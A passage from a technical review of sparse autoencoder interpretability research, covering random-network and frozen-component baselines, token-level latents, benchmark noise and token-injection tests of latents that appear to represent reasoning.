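Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of web text for each. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 latents active per token. They trained one SAE at every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. From each SAE they drew 100 latents at random. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions of these latents and judged new examples, using the fuzzing and detection tests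 introduced earlier.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results of the trained network and all three randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection and fuzzing gave similar results. The randomised versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored lower than the trained one, and this gap narrowed in larger models. Scores fell in later layers for the three smallest models but not for the 1-billion-parameter model. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control.

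Heap and colleagues write that the scores of Bricken and colleagues had "discriminated effectively" between random and trained one-layer models. The original results support this only when single-token latents are excluded, since the median score across all latents was higher for the shuffled model. The findings of the two studies are therefore closer than this summary suggests. The later paper mainly adds that the problem persists in much larger models, across many layers and with several kinds of randomisation.

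Reconstruction did not clearly separate the trained network from the randomised ones either. On explained variance and related measures, the randomised networks were closer to the trained network than to the control. The re-randomised versions were closer to the trained network than step 0 was, particularly in the total value of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that weight size is responsible, since only the re-randomised versions preserve the trained network's weight sizes. If so, a null model with the wrong weight sizes could make a trained network look distinctive for reasons unrelated to what it learned about language.

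Loss recovered cannot be used for comparison here because a random network predicts text very poorly with either its original activations or the reconstructions.

The main result did not depend much on how the SAEs were trained. Results were similar with ten times as much data for the 70-million and 410-million models, and with other dictionary sizes and fewer active latents for the 160-million model. Heap and colleagues also trained deliberately limited SAEs on the 1-billion model, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. These SAEs had clearly worse explained variance than the full-sized ones, but their descriptions scored about as well. The score did drop sharply in the later layers, however, when they trained an SAE on only 1 million tokens.

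Heap and colleagues could have missed a small difference between trained and random networks, though not one as large as the gap between either and the control. For the largest model, they based each SAE's score on 100 of its 262,144 latents, and they repeated the experiment with several random seeds only for the smallest model.

### One fixed vector per token

The randomised versions differ in what they preserve, which helps narrow down the source of the high scores. Learned embeddings place words with related meanings near each other, so an SAE on a random network could pick up groups of related words from the embeddings alone. But scores stayed high when the embeddings were random too, so a high score does not require related words to have nearby embeddings.

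The control has the opposite combination, with trained layers and a new random vector every time a token occurs. It scored near chance even though its layers had learned everything that Pythia's layers learn. A consistent mapping from tokens to vectors thus seems to be enough for a high score in these tests, and trained layers do not produce a high score without one. The control is also very easy to beat, because it removes the identity of every token and almost any description that refers to words must fail. Scoring higher than the control therefore shows only that an SAE's latents depend on the text.

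In the 6.9-billion-parameter model with random layers and learned embeddings, one latent in layer 16 fired on the token "record" and scored 0.969 on fuzzing. Another, in layer 12, fired on "hand". The Llama model described it as referring to parts of the body or objects held in the hand, although three of the five sample texts contained the phrase "on the other hand". It still scored 0.917. A judge looking for hands will pick out the token "hand" whatever the phrase around it means, so the wrong description did little to lower the score.

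When the embeddings were random as well, a latent at layer 20 fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its description mentioned people or entities with authority or possessions. A reader who saw only this description could easily think the network had learned an abstract concept, even though it had learned nothing.

Some latents of the trained model had the opposite problem. All five sample texts for one latent at layer 28 mentioned Procter & Gamble or its founders. Llama described this latent as responding to short word fragments, and the latent scored 0.713, well below the one for "record". The score partly measures how easy a latent is to describe, so it favours the simple latents that a random network also provides.

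### Why a random network preserves sparse structure

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the resemblance between trained and random networks. The input may already have sparse structure that random layers preserve, or the random layers may create or strengthen such structure.

The first explanation has a short mathematical argument for a single matrix. Suppose that an input $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, plus some noise:

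$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ is a long list of mostly zero strengths, and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The same few entries of $z$ are active with the same strengths, but each now multiplies a column of $WD$ instead of a column of $D$, and the noise has covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$. The output therefore has a sparse description whenever the input does, whether or not $W$ is learned.

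The three directions from the earlier example, 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, can serve as $D$. Take an arbitrary matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

It turns the directions into

$$Wd_1 = (1,\ -1), \quad Wd_2 = (1.23,\ 1.37), \quad Wd_3 = (-2.23,\ -0.37)$$

When only the second feature is active, at strength 2, the input is $x = (-1,\ 1.73)$. Multiplying by $W$ gives $Wx = (2.46,\ 2.73)$, which is twice the new second direction, allowing for rounding. An SAE trained on the outputs would need a new dictionary, but it could still describe this input with one active latent.

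Token embeddings fit this scheme exactly. Let $z$ be a sparse vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, equal to 1 for the current token and 0 for all others, and let the columns of $D$ be the embeddings. Then $x = Dz$ without noise. Random embeddings are another choice of $D$. The control draws a new $D$ at every token, so there is no fixed dictionary to find.

This could also explain why scores rise with model size. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs for the 70-million-parameter model have 32,768 latents, too few to give each token its own, while those for the largest model have about five latents per token. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that each latent in a smaller SAE must account for more of the input and is therefore harder to describe.

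Besides multiplying by a matrix, a real layer mixes in information from other tokens and applies nonlinear functions such as ReLU. The residual stream helps preserve the input, but the algebra does not cover the nonlinear functions. Heap and colleagues tested these functions with small, random two-layer networks that had no attention or residual stream.

The simplest test used three sparse features drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large, and projected them onto two dimensions. When plotted, such data form arms along the feature directions. The arms were still visible after a random network had processed the data, and fewer points lay between them, which suggests that the network might have strengthened the structure.

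A larger test used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about 5 active at a time. Heap and colleagues also created normally distributed comparison data with the same mean and spread but no sparse features. They trained ReLU SAEs on both data sets, before and after passing them through the random network, and measured how sparse the latents could be at a given explained variance. Before the network, the data with sparse features allowed much sparser reconstructions than the comparison data. This advantage almost disappeared in the network's outputs, which allowed fairly sparse reconstructions whether or not the inputs had contained sparse features.

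Good reconstruction from a few latents is therefore poor evidence that the original data contained sparse features, since a random layer can make featureless data look similar. But the test does not show that the random network created features in any meaningful sense. Once the data have passed through the network, the decoder directions can no longer be checked against the known original directions. Heap and colleagues used sparse reconstruction instead, a measure that was misleading in several examples in the previous section.

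Heap and colleagues ran the same procedure on Pythia's embeddings and on GloVe vectors, an older set of word representations built from how often words occur together. GloVe vectors allowed sparser reconstructions than matched random data, but the margin was smaller than for the artificial features. Passing either the embeddings or the GloVe vectors through a random network improved the results. Both explanations therefore have some support, and they do not decide between them for full transformers.

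Under either explanation, the SAE may be describing the random network correctly. A random network does carry the current token's identity from layer to layer, and Heap and colleagues acknowledge that one could call this a basic form of computation. It would be a mistake, though, to treat an accurate description of a latent as a finding about what the network learned in training.

### Token entropy

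If the randomised networks score well because of single-token latents, a measure of how many tokens a latent responds to should distinguish them from the trained network. Heap and colleagues used entropy. For each latent they took the text that activated it most and added up its values for each distinct token. If $p_t$ is the share of the total that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

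A latent that fires only on "record" has an entropy of zero. The entropy grows as the latent's activity spreads over more tokens.

In the trained network, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones. In the randomised networks, it was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth. The control had high entropy throughout, as expected when the vectors are unrelated to the tokens.

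High entropy alone does not indicate a meaningful latent, since the control's latents were spread over many tokens and nobody could describe them. Considering entropy together with the fuzzing score is more informative. In the randomised versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, latents that fired on more tokens tended to have worse fuzzing scores. This tendency was weaker in the trained model, where some latents fired on many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

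One such latent, at layer 16 of the trained model, had an entropy of 0.414 and a score of 0.957. Its description was about numbers used as identifiers, and the sample texts included house numbers in Austrian, Swiss and Italian addresses. This latent groups different tokens by their role in the text. A latent with similar entropy (0.367) at layer 8 of a randomised model scored 0.660. It fired in passages about neonicotinoid pesticides and in others about canoes, and seems to combine unrelated words or fragments.

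This result supports SAEs against a sweeping reading of the paper's title. Heap and colleagues claim that average automated scores do not show whether an SAE has found more in a trained network than in a random one. They do not claim that SAEs never find more. They also limit the evidence to the Pythia family, one collection of text and one model for writing descriptions.

They call the entropy analysis preliminary. Entropy can understate or overstate how abstract a latent is, because it measures the variety of tokens the latent fires on, which tends to accompany abstraction but is not the same thing. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents in a large dictionary that mainly responded to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical or scientific prose. Such latents have an entropy close to zero, yet they depend on more than the current token. A latent could also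 fire on many tokens, and so have high entropy, because it mixes several unrelated features.

### Token latents in trained networks

Latents for individual tokens are also common in SAEs trained on ordinary, trained networks. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that between 35% and 45% of the latents in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. At layer 8 of 12, about 76% of latents responded to at least one token presented without any other text.

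They attribute this to two causes. Some short sequences of tokens are more than a million times as common as others. A random sample of text therefore contains many repeats of the common sequences, and an SAE trained on it reduces its average error most by reconstructing them well. In the SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm examined, the error was lower for more common tokens.

The other cause is that the last few tokens determine much of an activation, even in deep layers. Dooms and Wilhelm ran GPT-2 small on complete passages and then on only the last few tokens of each. With three tokens, the activations were generally close to the originals at every layer. A dictionary with many token latents is therefore partly accurate, because the network does represent the most recent tokens. But such latents are little help in understanding anything more complex that the network does.

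Dooms and Wilhelm proposed to handle this part of the activation separately. They gave the SAE a table with one learned vector for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, and added the vector for the current token to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Each token's entry in the table starts as the activation the token produces when it appears alone. The encoder stays the same, but the latents no longer need to reconstruct what the table supplies.

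These SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents. Fewer than 5% of their latents fired strongly on a token presented alone. Dooms and Wilhelm also tested three layers of Pythia-1.4B, measuring how much the reconstruction increased the model's prediction loss. Adding the table reduced this increase from 7.6% to 4.5% at layer 12, and from 15.5% to 12.1% at layer 20. The relative reduction was smaller in the deeper layer, as expected if later layers depend less on the current token alone. But both SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, which Dooms and Wilhelm consider too few for full training.

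Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each of several SAEs without knowing which SAE each came from. Adding the table raised the average complexity of TopK latents from 1.7 to 3.0, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). Average consistency, or how well a latent keeps to its apparent pattern, rose from 3.4 to 4.2. Twenty latents per SAE is a very small sample, and they describe the ratings as preliminary. Even so, the experiment suggests that some of the latents' simplicity comes from token frequency in the training text and is not a fixed limit of the method.

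The same table could directly test whether token latents explain the high scores of random networks. If they do, using the table to supply the token's contribution should leave few latents that anyone can describe accurately in a random network, and more in a trained one.

### Chess games and a different standard

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied SAEs on language models trained to continue transcripts of chess and Othello games. For games, unlike ordinary text, researchers can list the features that a good SAE should find, such as whether a knight stands on a particular square. According to Heap and colleagues, these SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from chess games when the transformer was trained than when its weights were random.

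Heap and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to differences between language and chess data. In language, concepts such as "serendipitous" are rare, and this sparsity matches the meaning of the text, so even a random network passes on sparse structure that people can interpret. But a useful chess concept, such as a fork in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, need not be rare.

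The standard of success may matter as much as the data. Whether a knight is still on a square ten moves after it arrived depends on the moves since then, so a latent that responds only to the current token cannot track it. By contrast, a latent for the word "record" gets a nearly perfect score on fuzzing. The chess study differs from the Pythia experiments in both its data and its standard of success, so it does not show which difference explains the clearer separation between trained and random networks.

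## Sparse autoencoders with parts fixed at random

Researchers can keep the network as trained, rather than randomising it, and prevent part of the SAE from learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained such SAEs for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which also contains the synthetic experiment with 3,200 features.

### Three baselines

Each latent has an encoder direction for reading the activation and a decoder direction for writing to the reconstruction. Every baseline restricts either the encoder directions or the decoder directions and trains the rest of the SAE as usual.

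In the Frozen Decoder, each latent has a random decoder direction that never changes. Training adjusts the encoder, so the SAE can learn when to use each direction but can't learn the directions themselves.

In the Frozen Encoder, by contrast, each latent reads the activation along a fixed random direction, which largely determines the texts it can fire on. Training adjusts only the latent's firing threshold and the direction it writes.

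The Soft-Frozen Decoder also starts with random decoder directions, but each can move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at or above 0.8. A projection step enforces this limit. The encoder trains freely.

Korznikov and colleagues tried two ways of drawing the random vectors. The first makes every direction equally likely. The second draws from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the vectors tend to point in the directions in which the activations vary most and therefore contain some information about the network. The main results use the better method for each baseline, which was the second for the Frozen Decoder and the first for the other two.

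The experiments covered layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32. Each SAE had 32 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Each was trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The trained SAEs and the baselines shared starting weights, data order and training settings.

### Scores at layer 12

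These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

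Probing accuracy is 0.5 for random guessing. Causal editing is the RAVEL score.

To test interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 latents from each SAE, excluding those that almost never fired. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most. It then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages activated the latent, as half of them did. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The Frozen Encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

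Some latents in the partly random SAE baselines had abstract-sounding descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness" and "names of sports teams". These examples came from the best-scoring latents in each sample, so they show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

### How far random directions go

A short calculation shows why a dictionary of random directions can reconstruct activations at all. Take an activation $x$ of length one in 2,304 dimensions. Its cosine similarity with a random direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. But the dictionary has 73,728 directions, and the 160 that point most nearly towards $x$ have cosines of about 0.066. Call these cosines $c_i$ and let

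$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{160} c_i^2 \approx 0.69$$

If the SAE adds up these 160 directions, each weighted by its cosine, the parts that point along $x$ reinforce one another and the other parts mostly cancel out. With the best overall scale, the sum explains a share of $x$ equal to

$$\frac{S}{1+S} \approx 0.41$$

This calculation assumes that activations spread evenly in all directions, which real activations do not, but its result is still close to the 0.43 that the Frozen Decoder reached when every starting direction was equally likely. An SAE can therefore explain this much variance without having learned any of the network's features. The trained SAE's 0.85 is well above this, so training does find structure in the activations, but that structure may not consist of the network's own features.

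Korznikov and colleagues suggest that chance also helps the baselines in probing, because some of their tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by accident. If the network represents a concept along one direction, about 150 of 73,728 random directions will have a cosine above 0.06 with it, and the closest will have a cosine of about 0.09. The probing test uses labelled examples to search the whole dictionary for the most useful latent, so it is likely to find one of these.

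A cosine as small as 0.09 can be enough to beat guessing. If the concept shifts the activation by a fifth of the activation's length, and everything else in the activation is spread evenly, a reading along the best random direction identifies the concept about 67% of the time. A larger shift would make the concept easier to detect.

The Frozen Encoder tests this explanation most directly, because its latents can match a concept only if their random reading directions happen to suit it. Its accuracy of 0.638 is 0.138 above guessing, compared with 0.221 for the trained SAE. Random reading directions account for about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The explanation applies less well to the two baselines with restricted decoders, because the encoder determines whether a latent fires and their encoders are fully trained.

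### Lazy training

The Soft-Frozen Decoder came from an observation by Korznikov and colleagues, who compared a JumpReLU SAE's decoder directions with their random starting points during training. After 5% of training, explained variance had reached 0.80, against a final value of 0.86, and most directions had moved little. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82, and the directions' cosine similarities with their starting points were still concentrated near 0.8.

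They call this pattern lazy training, a term from neural network theory for training that lowers the loss a lot while barely changing the weights. They hypothesize that SAEs reconstruct well by making small adjustments to random directions, without discovering the network's features. The Soft-Frozen Decoder tests this by keeping the directions near their starting points throughout training.

The published measurements cover only the first tenth of training, so they do not show where the directions of an ordinary SAE end up. Other work suggests that they keep moving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs from different random starts on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the decoder directions of TopK SAEs from different starts continued to grow more alike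 for more than 1,000 epochs. Their average similarity levelled off at 0.73, about 2.4 times the value for random dictionaries, although the directions need not have moved far from their starting points to become this similar.

Liu's result supports part of the hypothesis, because the SAEs reconstructed well long before their dictionaries reached this level of agreement. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same gap for SAEs trained with limited computing power. Reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was within 1.5% of the value expected by chance. If training stops when the loss levels off, the dictionary may therefore still depend heavily on its random initialization.

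### What a cosine of 0.8 allows

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the Soft-Frozen Decoder has almost no chance of representing the network's features. A latent can match a feature's direction only if that direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the latent's initial direction. For a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, they put the probability that any of the 73,728 latents is close enough below $10^{-315}$.

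The calculation is correct for an exact match, but a latent can learn a lot about a feature without matching it exactly. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by about 37 degrees. If $w_0$ is the starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, both of length one, the limit permits

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$$

This latent has a cosine of 0.6 with $u$, about 30 times the typical value for a random pair. Under stricter limits, the latent could still reach a cosine of 0.44 with $u$ if the minimum cosine were 0.9, and 0.31 if it were 0.95.

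The limit constrains single latents much more than groups of them, because latents can combine. If ten latents with unrelated starting points all turn towards $u$ as far as the limit allows and fire equally, their random parts largely cancel, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.92 with $u$.

With the same kind of random start, the BatchTopK SAE explained 43% of the variance when its decoder was fixed and 78.5% when the decoder could move within the soft limit. That increase closes more than four fifths of the gap to the fully trained SAE. The editing score also rose, from 0.562 to 0.728. The probing score did not improve; it was 0.669 with the fixed decoder and 0.659 with the soft limit.

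The Soft-Frozen Decoder is thus better understood as an SAE with restricted learning than as a random one, so its results do not show that an SAE can work without learning. But each latent at the limit still has 64% of its squared length along its random starting direction, and edits with these latents worked as well as edits with fully trained ones. A high RAVEL score therefore does not require each latent to have a clean direction of its own.

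### Whether the baselines match trained SAEs

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports in its abstract that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matched the trained SAEs in both probing and editing. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 in probing but only 0.55 in editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 in editing but only 0.66 in probing.

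A short summary of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, makes stronger claims. It describes the frozen components as "never trained" and the SAEs as "barely better than random baselines". "Never trained" does not fit the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which produced the editing score.

Results for the other sites and designs give a fuller picture. The paper compares trained SAEs with baselines at three sites, for BatchTopK and JumpReLU. At each site and for each design there are five baselines, because the Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder each come in two versions with different random vectors. That makes 30 comparisons per test. The table counts those in which the trained SAE was significantly better:

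| Test | Against Soft-Frozen Decoder | Against strictly frozen baselines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 | 30 of 30 |
| Probing, one latent | 2 of 6 | 19 of 24 | 21 of 30 |
| Causal editing | 0 of 6 | 20 of 24 | 20 of 30 |

The trained SAEs therefore beat the strictly frozen baselines in most cases. These totals slightly understate the baselines' performance because they include each one's weaker type of random start. They also include a Frozen Decoder for Llama that failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy of exactly 0.5.

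A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.806 in one-latent probing and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.758. This difference of 0.048 is larger than the headline difference, but it was not significant because the scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.032 and 0.037.

The size of the gap also depended on the layer and the SAE design. The gap was smallest for JumpReLU at layer 12, where the trained SAE scored 0.704 and a Frozen Decoder, whose directions were drawn without using the activations, scored 0.702. At layer 19, the trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.813 and its best baseline scored 0.736.

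The trained SAEs mostly had a larger lead when probes used five latents instead of one. At layer 12, the best BatchTopK baseline was 0.029 behind with one latent and 0.052 behind with five. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that frozen SAEs are less able to combine latents that carry complementary information. A dictionary can do well in the one-latent test with a single lucky latent, but having several useful ones helps in the five-latent test.

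### Editing scores near 0.5

The causal editing results at layers other than 12 are hard to interpret. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored about 0.51 and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama, the trained SAEs scored about 0.53 and the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

RAVEL averages the Cause and Isolation scores, so an edit that changed nothing would get 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolation, or 0.5 overall. Scores would be this close to 0.5 if edits rarely worked with any of the SAEs. The similar scores at these two sites, and the small significant differences between them, are therefore weak evidence about whether a random SAE is as good as a trained one or worse.

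The informative results come from layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE clearly exceeded 0.5. So did the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which reached 0.78 when Korznikov and colleagues raised its L0 to 320. The strictly frozen baselines scored lower, but some were still well above 0.5. The Frozen Encoder's score of 0.641 is notable because its encoder directions are random. Part of its success may come from the trained mask, which can select a useful combination from a very large set of latents.

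### Noise in the benchmark

Small gaps between trained and frozen SAEs could also mean that the tests are too noisy to separate them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined this problem for *SAEBench*, which he helped to create. He ran each test five times on the same public SAE from *Gemma Scope*, changing only the random seed. From the spread of the results he calculated how far apart two single runs must be before the difference is reliable:

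| Test | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.035 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.004 |

The headline gap in one-latent probing, 0.029, is below this threshold, so it could not be established from a single run of each SAE. The five-latent gap, 0.052, is well above its threshold. These thresholds are only a guide, because they leave out the variation from retraining an SAE, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* may have used different test settings.

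Chanin's SAE came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and had about 65,000 latents, so its scores also show that the trained SAEs in the frozen comparison were not unusually weak. In probing, it scored 0.722 with one latent and 0.852 with five, almost the same as the trained BatchTopK SAE's 0.721 and 0.849. In RAVEL, it scored 0.706, against 0.720 for the BatchTopK SAE.

Chanin then trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random starts. In one-latent probing, a different variant scored best each time. A newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, separated the variants better, although the differences were small. Running the frozen baselines on this version would help show whether their good results depend on the small number of datasets.

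Noise is only a partial defence of SAEs, however. A trained dictionary and a random one should differ much more than the Matryoshka variants, which differed in one setting. If both dictionaries get nearly the same score on a benchmark, that score is little evidence of what the SAE has learned.

Two other *SAEBench* tests have a more serious fault. Both remove selected latents and measure the effect on classifiers. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the latents tied to one class, such as a profession, harms the classifier for that class more than the others. Spurious correlation removal checks whether removing latents for an unwanted cue makes a biased classifier less biased. When Chanin removed 500 latents, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, so a researcher relying on these scores would conclude that training had made the SAEs worse.

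### An image model and the revised conclusion

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to text. They took published SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP's image network and made copies with the same structure but random weights. These copies were not trained at all, unlike the baselines for language models. From each SAE they chose latents that fired on fewer than 0.1% of inputs, then displayed images that activated each latent at four levels, from its strongest response down to the 25th percentile.

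Showing weaker responses is useful because a latent can look consistent in its top images but respond to unrelated ones at lower activations. However, readers compare the image grids by eye, with no score or blind rating. The comparison can show that a random latent sometimes appears meaningful, but not how often this happens or whether trained latents do better on average.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* now has a narrower conclusion than in its first version. In the February 2026 abstract, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, they conclude that current evaluation metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. They describe their work as a contribution to better evaluation, "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm".

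The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that trained SAEs usually outperform strictly frozen ones, but that a frozen SAE can score high enough on a given test to look successful without a trained baseline for comparison. Heap and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from random networks.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, repeat the training with several random seeds where possible, and report the gap on each test separately. Training one of their SAEs took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so three baselines would add about a day and a half per seed. The researchers have not tested transcoders or crosscoders, which have different training objectives and would need their own baselines.

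## Tests of single latents: concept or accompanying cue

Random baselines test a whole dictionary, so they do not show whether a particular latent has the right label. Ma and colleagues tested individual latents that appear to represent reasoning. They used texts that contained either reasoning or a cue that often accompanies it, but not both. None of the latents they examined in full passed.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

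Papers on SAEs use "spurious" for two different problems. In the first, the network relies on a misleading cue and a latent correctly reveals it. In the second, a latent responds to a cue that accompanies a concept, but its label names the concept.

Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, describe a network that may rely on a misleading cue. They trained a TopK SAE on Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects in images from written descriptions, and inspected the 64 image regions that activated each latent most strongly. One latent fired on regions that contained hands. It was often active when the model predicted a knife or a mobile phone, even if the object was absent or hard to make out. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes treats a hand as evidence of a handheld object.

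If they are right, "hands" is an accurate label and the fault lies in the object detector. The SAE would have been useful because it exposed a weakness that could cause errors. But their only evidence is a correlation they found by looking at images. A direct test would be to remove the latent's contribution and check whether the model falsely detected fewer knives.

A latent can also be mislabelled. One that fires on the word "wait" might be labelled "backtracking", which means abandoning one line of reasoning and trying another. The network may represent backtracking well elsewhere, so the mislabelled latent is not evidence of a weakness in the network. The latent detects backtracking only as long as the word and the behaviour occur together, and probes that rely on this kind of correlation can also fail on new data.

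### Selecting candidates by contrast

Ma and colleagues first looked for latents that were more active on reasoning text than on ordinary text. The reasoning text consisted of step-by-step solutions to 1,000 difficult mathematics problems (the s1K-1.1 collection) and about 6,000 questions on many subjects (the General Inquiry collection). The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other writing.

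They sampled 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest value in each text. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{R}} - \bar{a}_{\text{NR}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\text{R}}$ is the latent's average on reasoning text, $\bar{a}_{\text{NR}}$ is its average on ordinary text, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The 100 latents with the highest $d$ became the candidates, provided they also passed minimum statistical thresholds.

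Ma and colleagues repeated this for 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, text collection and ranking method. The main results come from 14 of these, which cover three layers each of Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, and one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length.

In the main results, the candidates' average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. These differences are medium to large by convention, but the values for reasoning and ordinary texts still overlap substantially. In one configuration with an average $d$ of 0.83, a typical candidate had a higher value on a random reasoning text than on a random ordinary text only about 67% of the time.

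The candidates also depended heavily on which collection of reasoning text was used. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates found with the mathematics collection were also among the 100 found with General Inquiry. Latents for reasoning in general should appear in both lists. The small overlap could mean that many candidates reflect the style of one collection, though mathematics and general questions may also require different kinds of reasoning.

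### Injecting tokens

Ma and colleagues next tested whether a few words could activate a candidate latent without any reasoning in the text. For each latent, they found the single tokens and the two- or three-token sequences that activated it most on average. They inserted some of these into 500 ordinary excerpts and compared the latent's activations with those on 500 unaltered excerpts, again using Cohen's $d$.

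They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens. In some, they put three tokens at the start of the text, scattered them through it, or replaced random words with them. In others, they inserted short sequences or kept the words that usually came before a token. Each latent's result is the largest effect among the eight.

This table gives the share of candidates that responded at all ($d$ of at least 0.2) and the share with a large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8), for candidates ranked by Cohen's $d$:

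| Model | Any response | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

The abstract reports that 45–90% of candidates responded. It mentions 22 configurations, but this range comes from the 14 in the main results. Across all 22, the range is 43–96%. More importantly, the 45–90% range includes small effects. In the main results, 44% of candidates showed a large effect, 12% a medium one, 18% a small one and 26% none.

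A small effect is weak evidence that a latent merely detects a cue, because something other than the tokens could still account for most of its activity on reasoning text. The effect can be compared with the difference between reasoning and ordinary text that made the latent a candidate. On this comparison, the case for cue latents is much stronger for some models than for others. At layer 27 of Gemma-3-4B, on the mathematics collection, injecting a few tokens had an average effect of 1.47, which exceeded the original difference of 0.89. For Gemma-2-2B the figures were 0.28 and 0.64, so the tokens reproduced less than half of the difference.

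Taking the largest of eight effects makes a positive result more likely, but chance alone cannot explain the totals. With 500 excerpts in each group, an unaffected latent would have less than a 1% chance of reaching a $d$ of 0.2 in at least one of eight attempts. More seriously, Ma and colleagues compared the altered excerpts with untouched text rather than with text containing randomly inserted words, so some of the smaller effects could come from the disruption itself.

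### Searching for counterexamples

Latents that did not respond to injected tokens could still depend on a longer phrase or a style of writing. Ma and colleagues call these latents context-dependent. They examined up to 20 per configuration, for a total of 248 in the main results, with the help of Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro.

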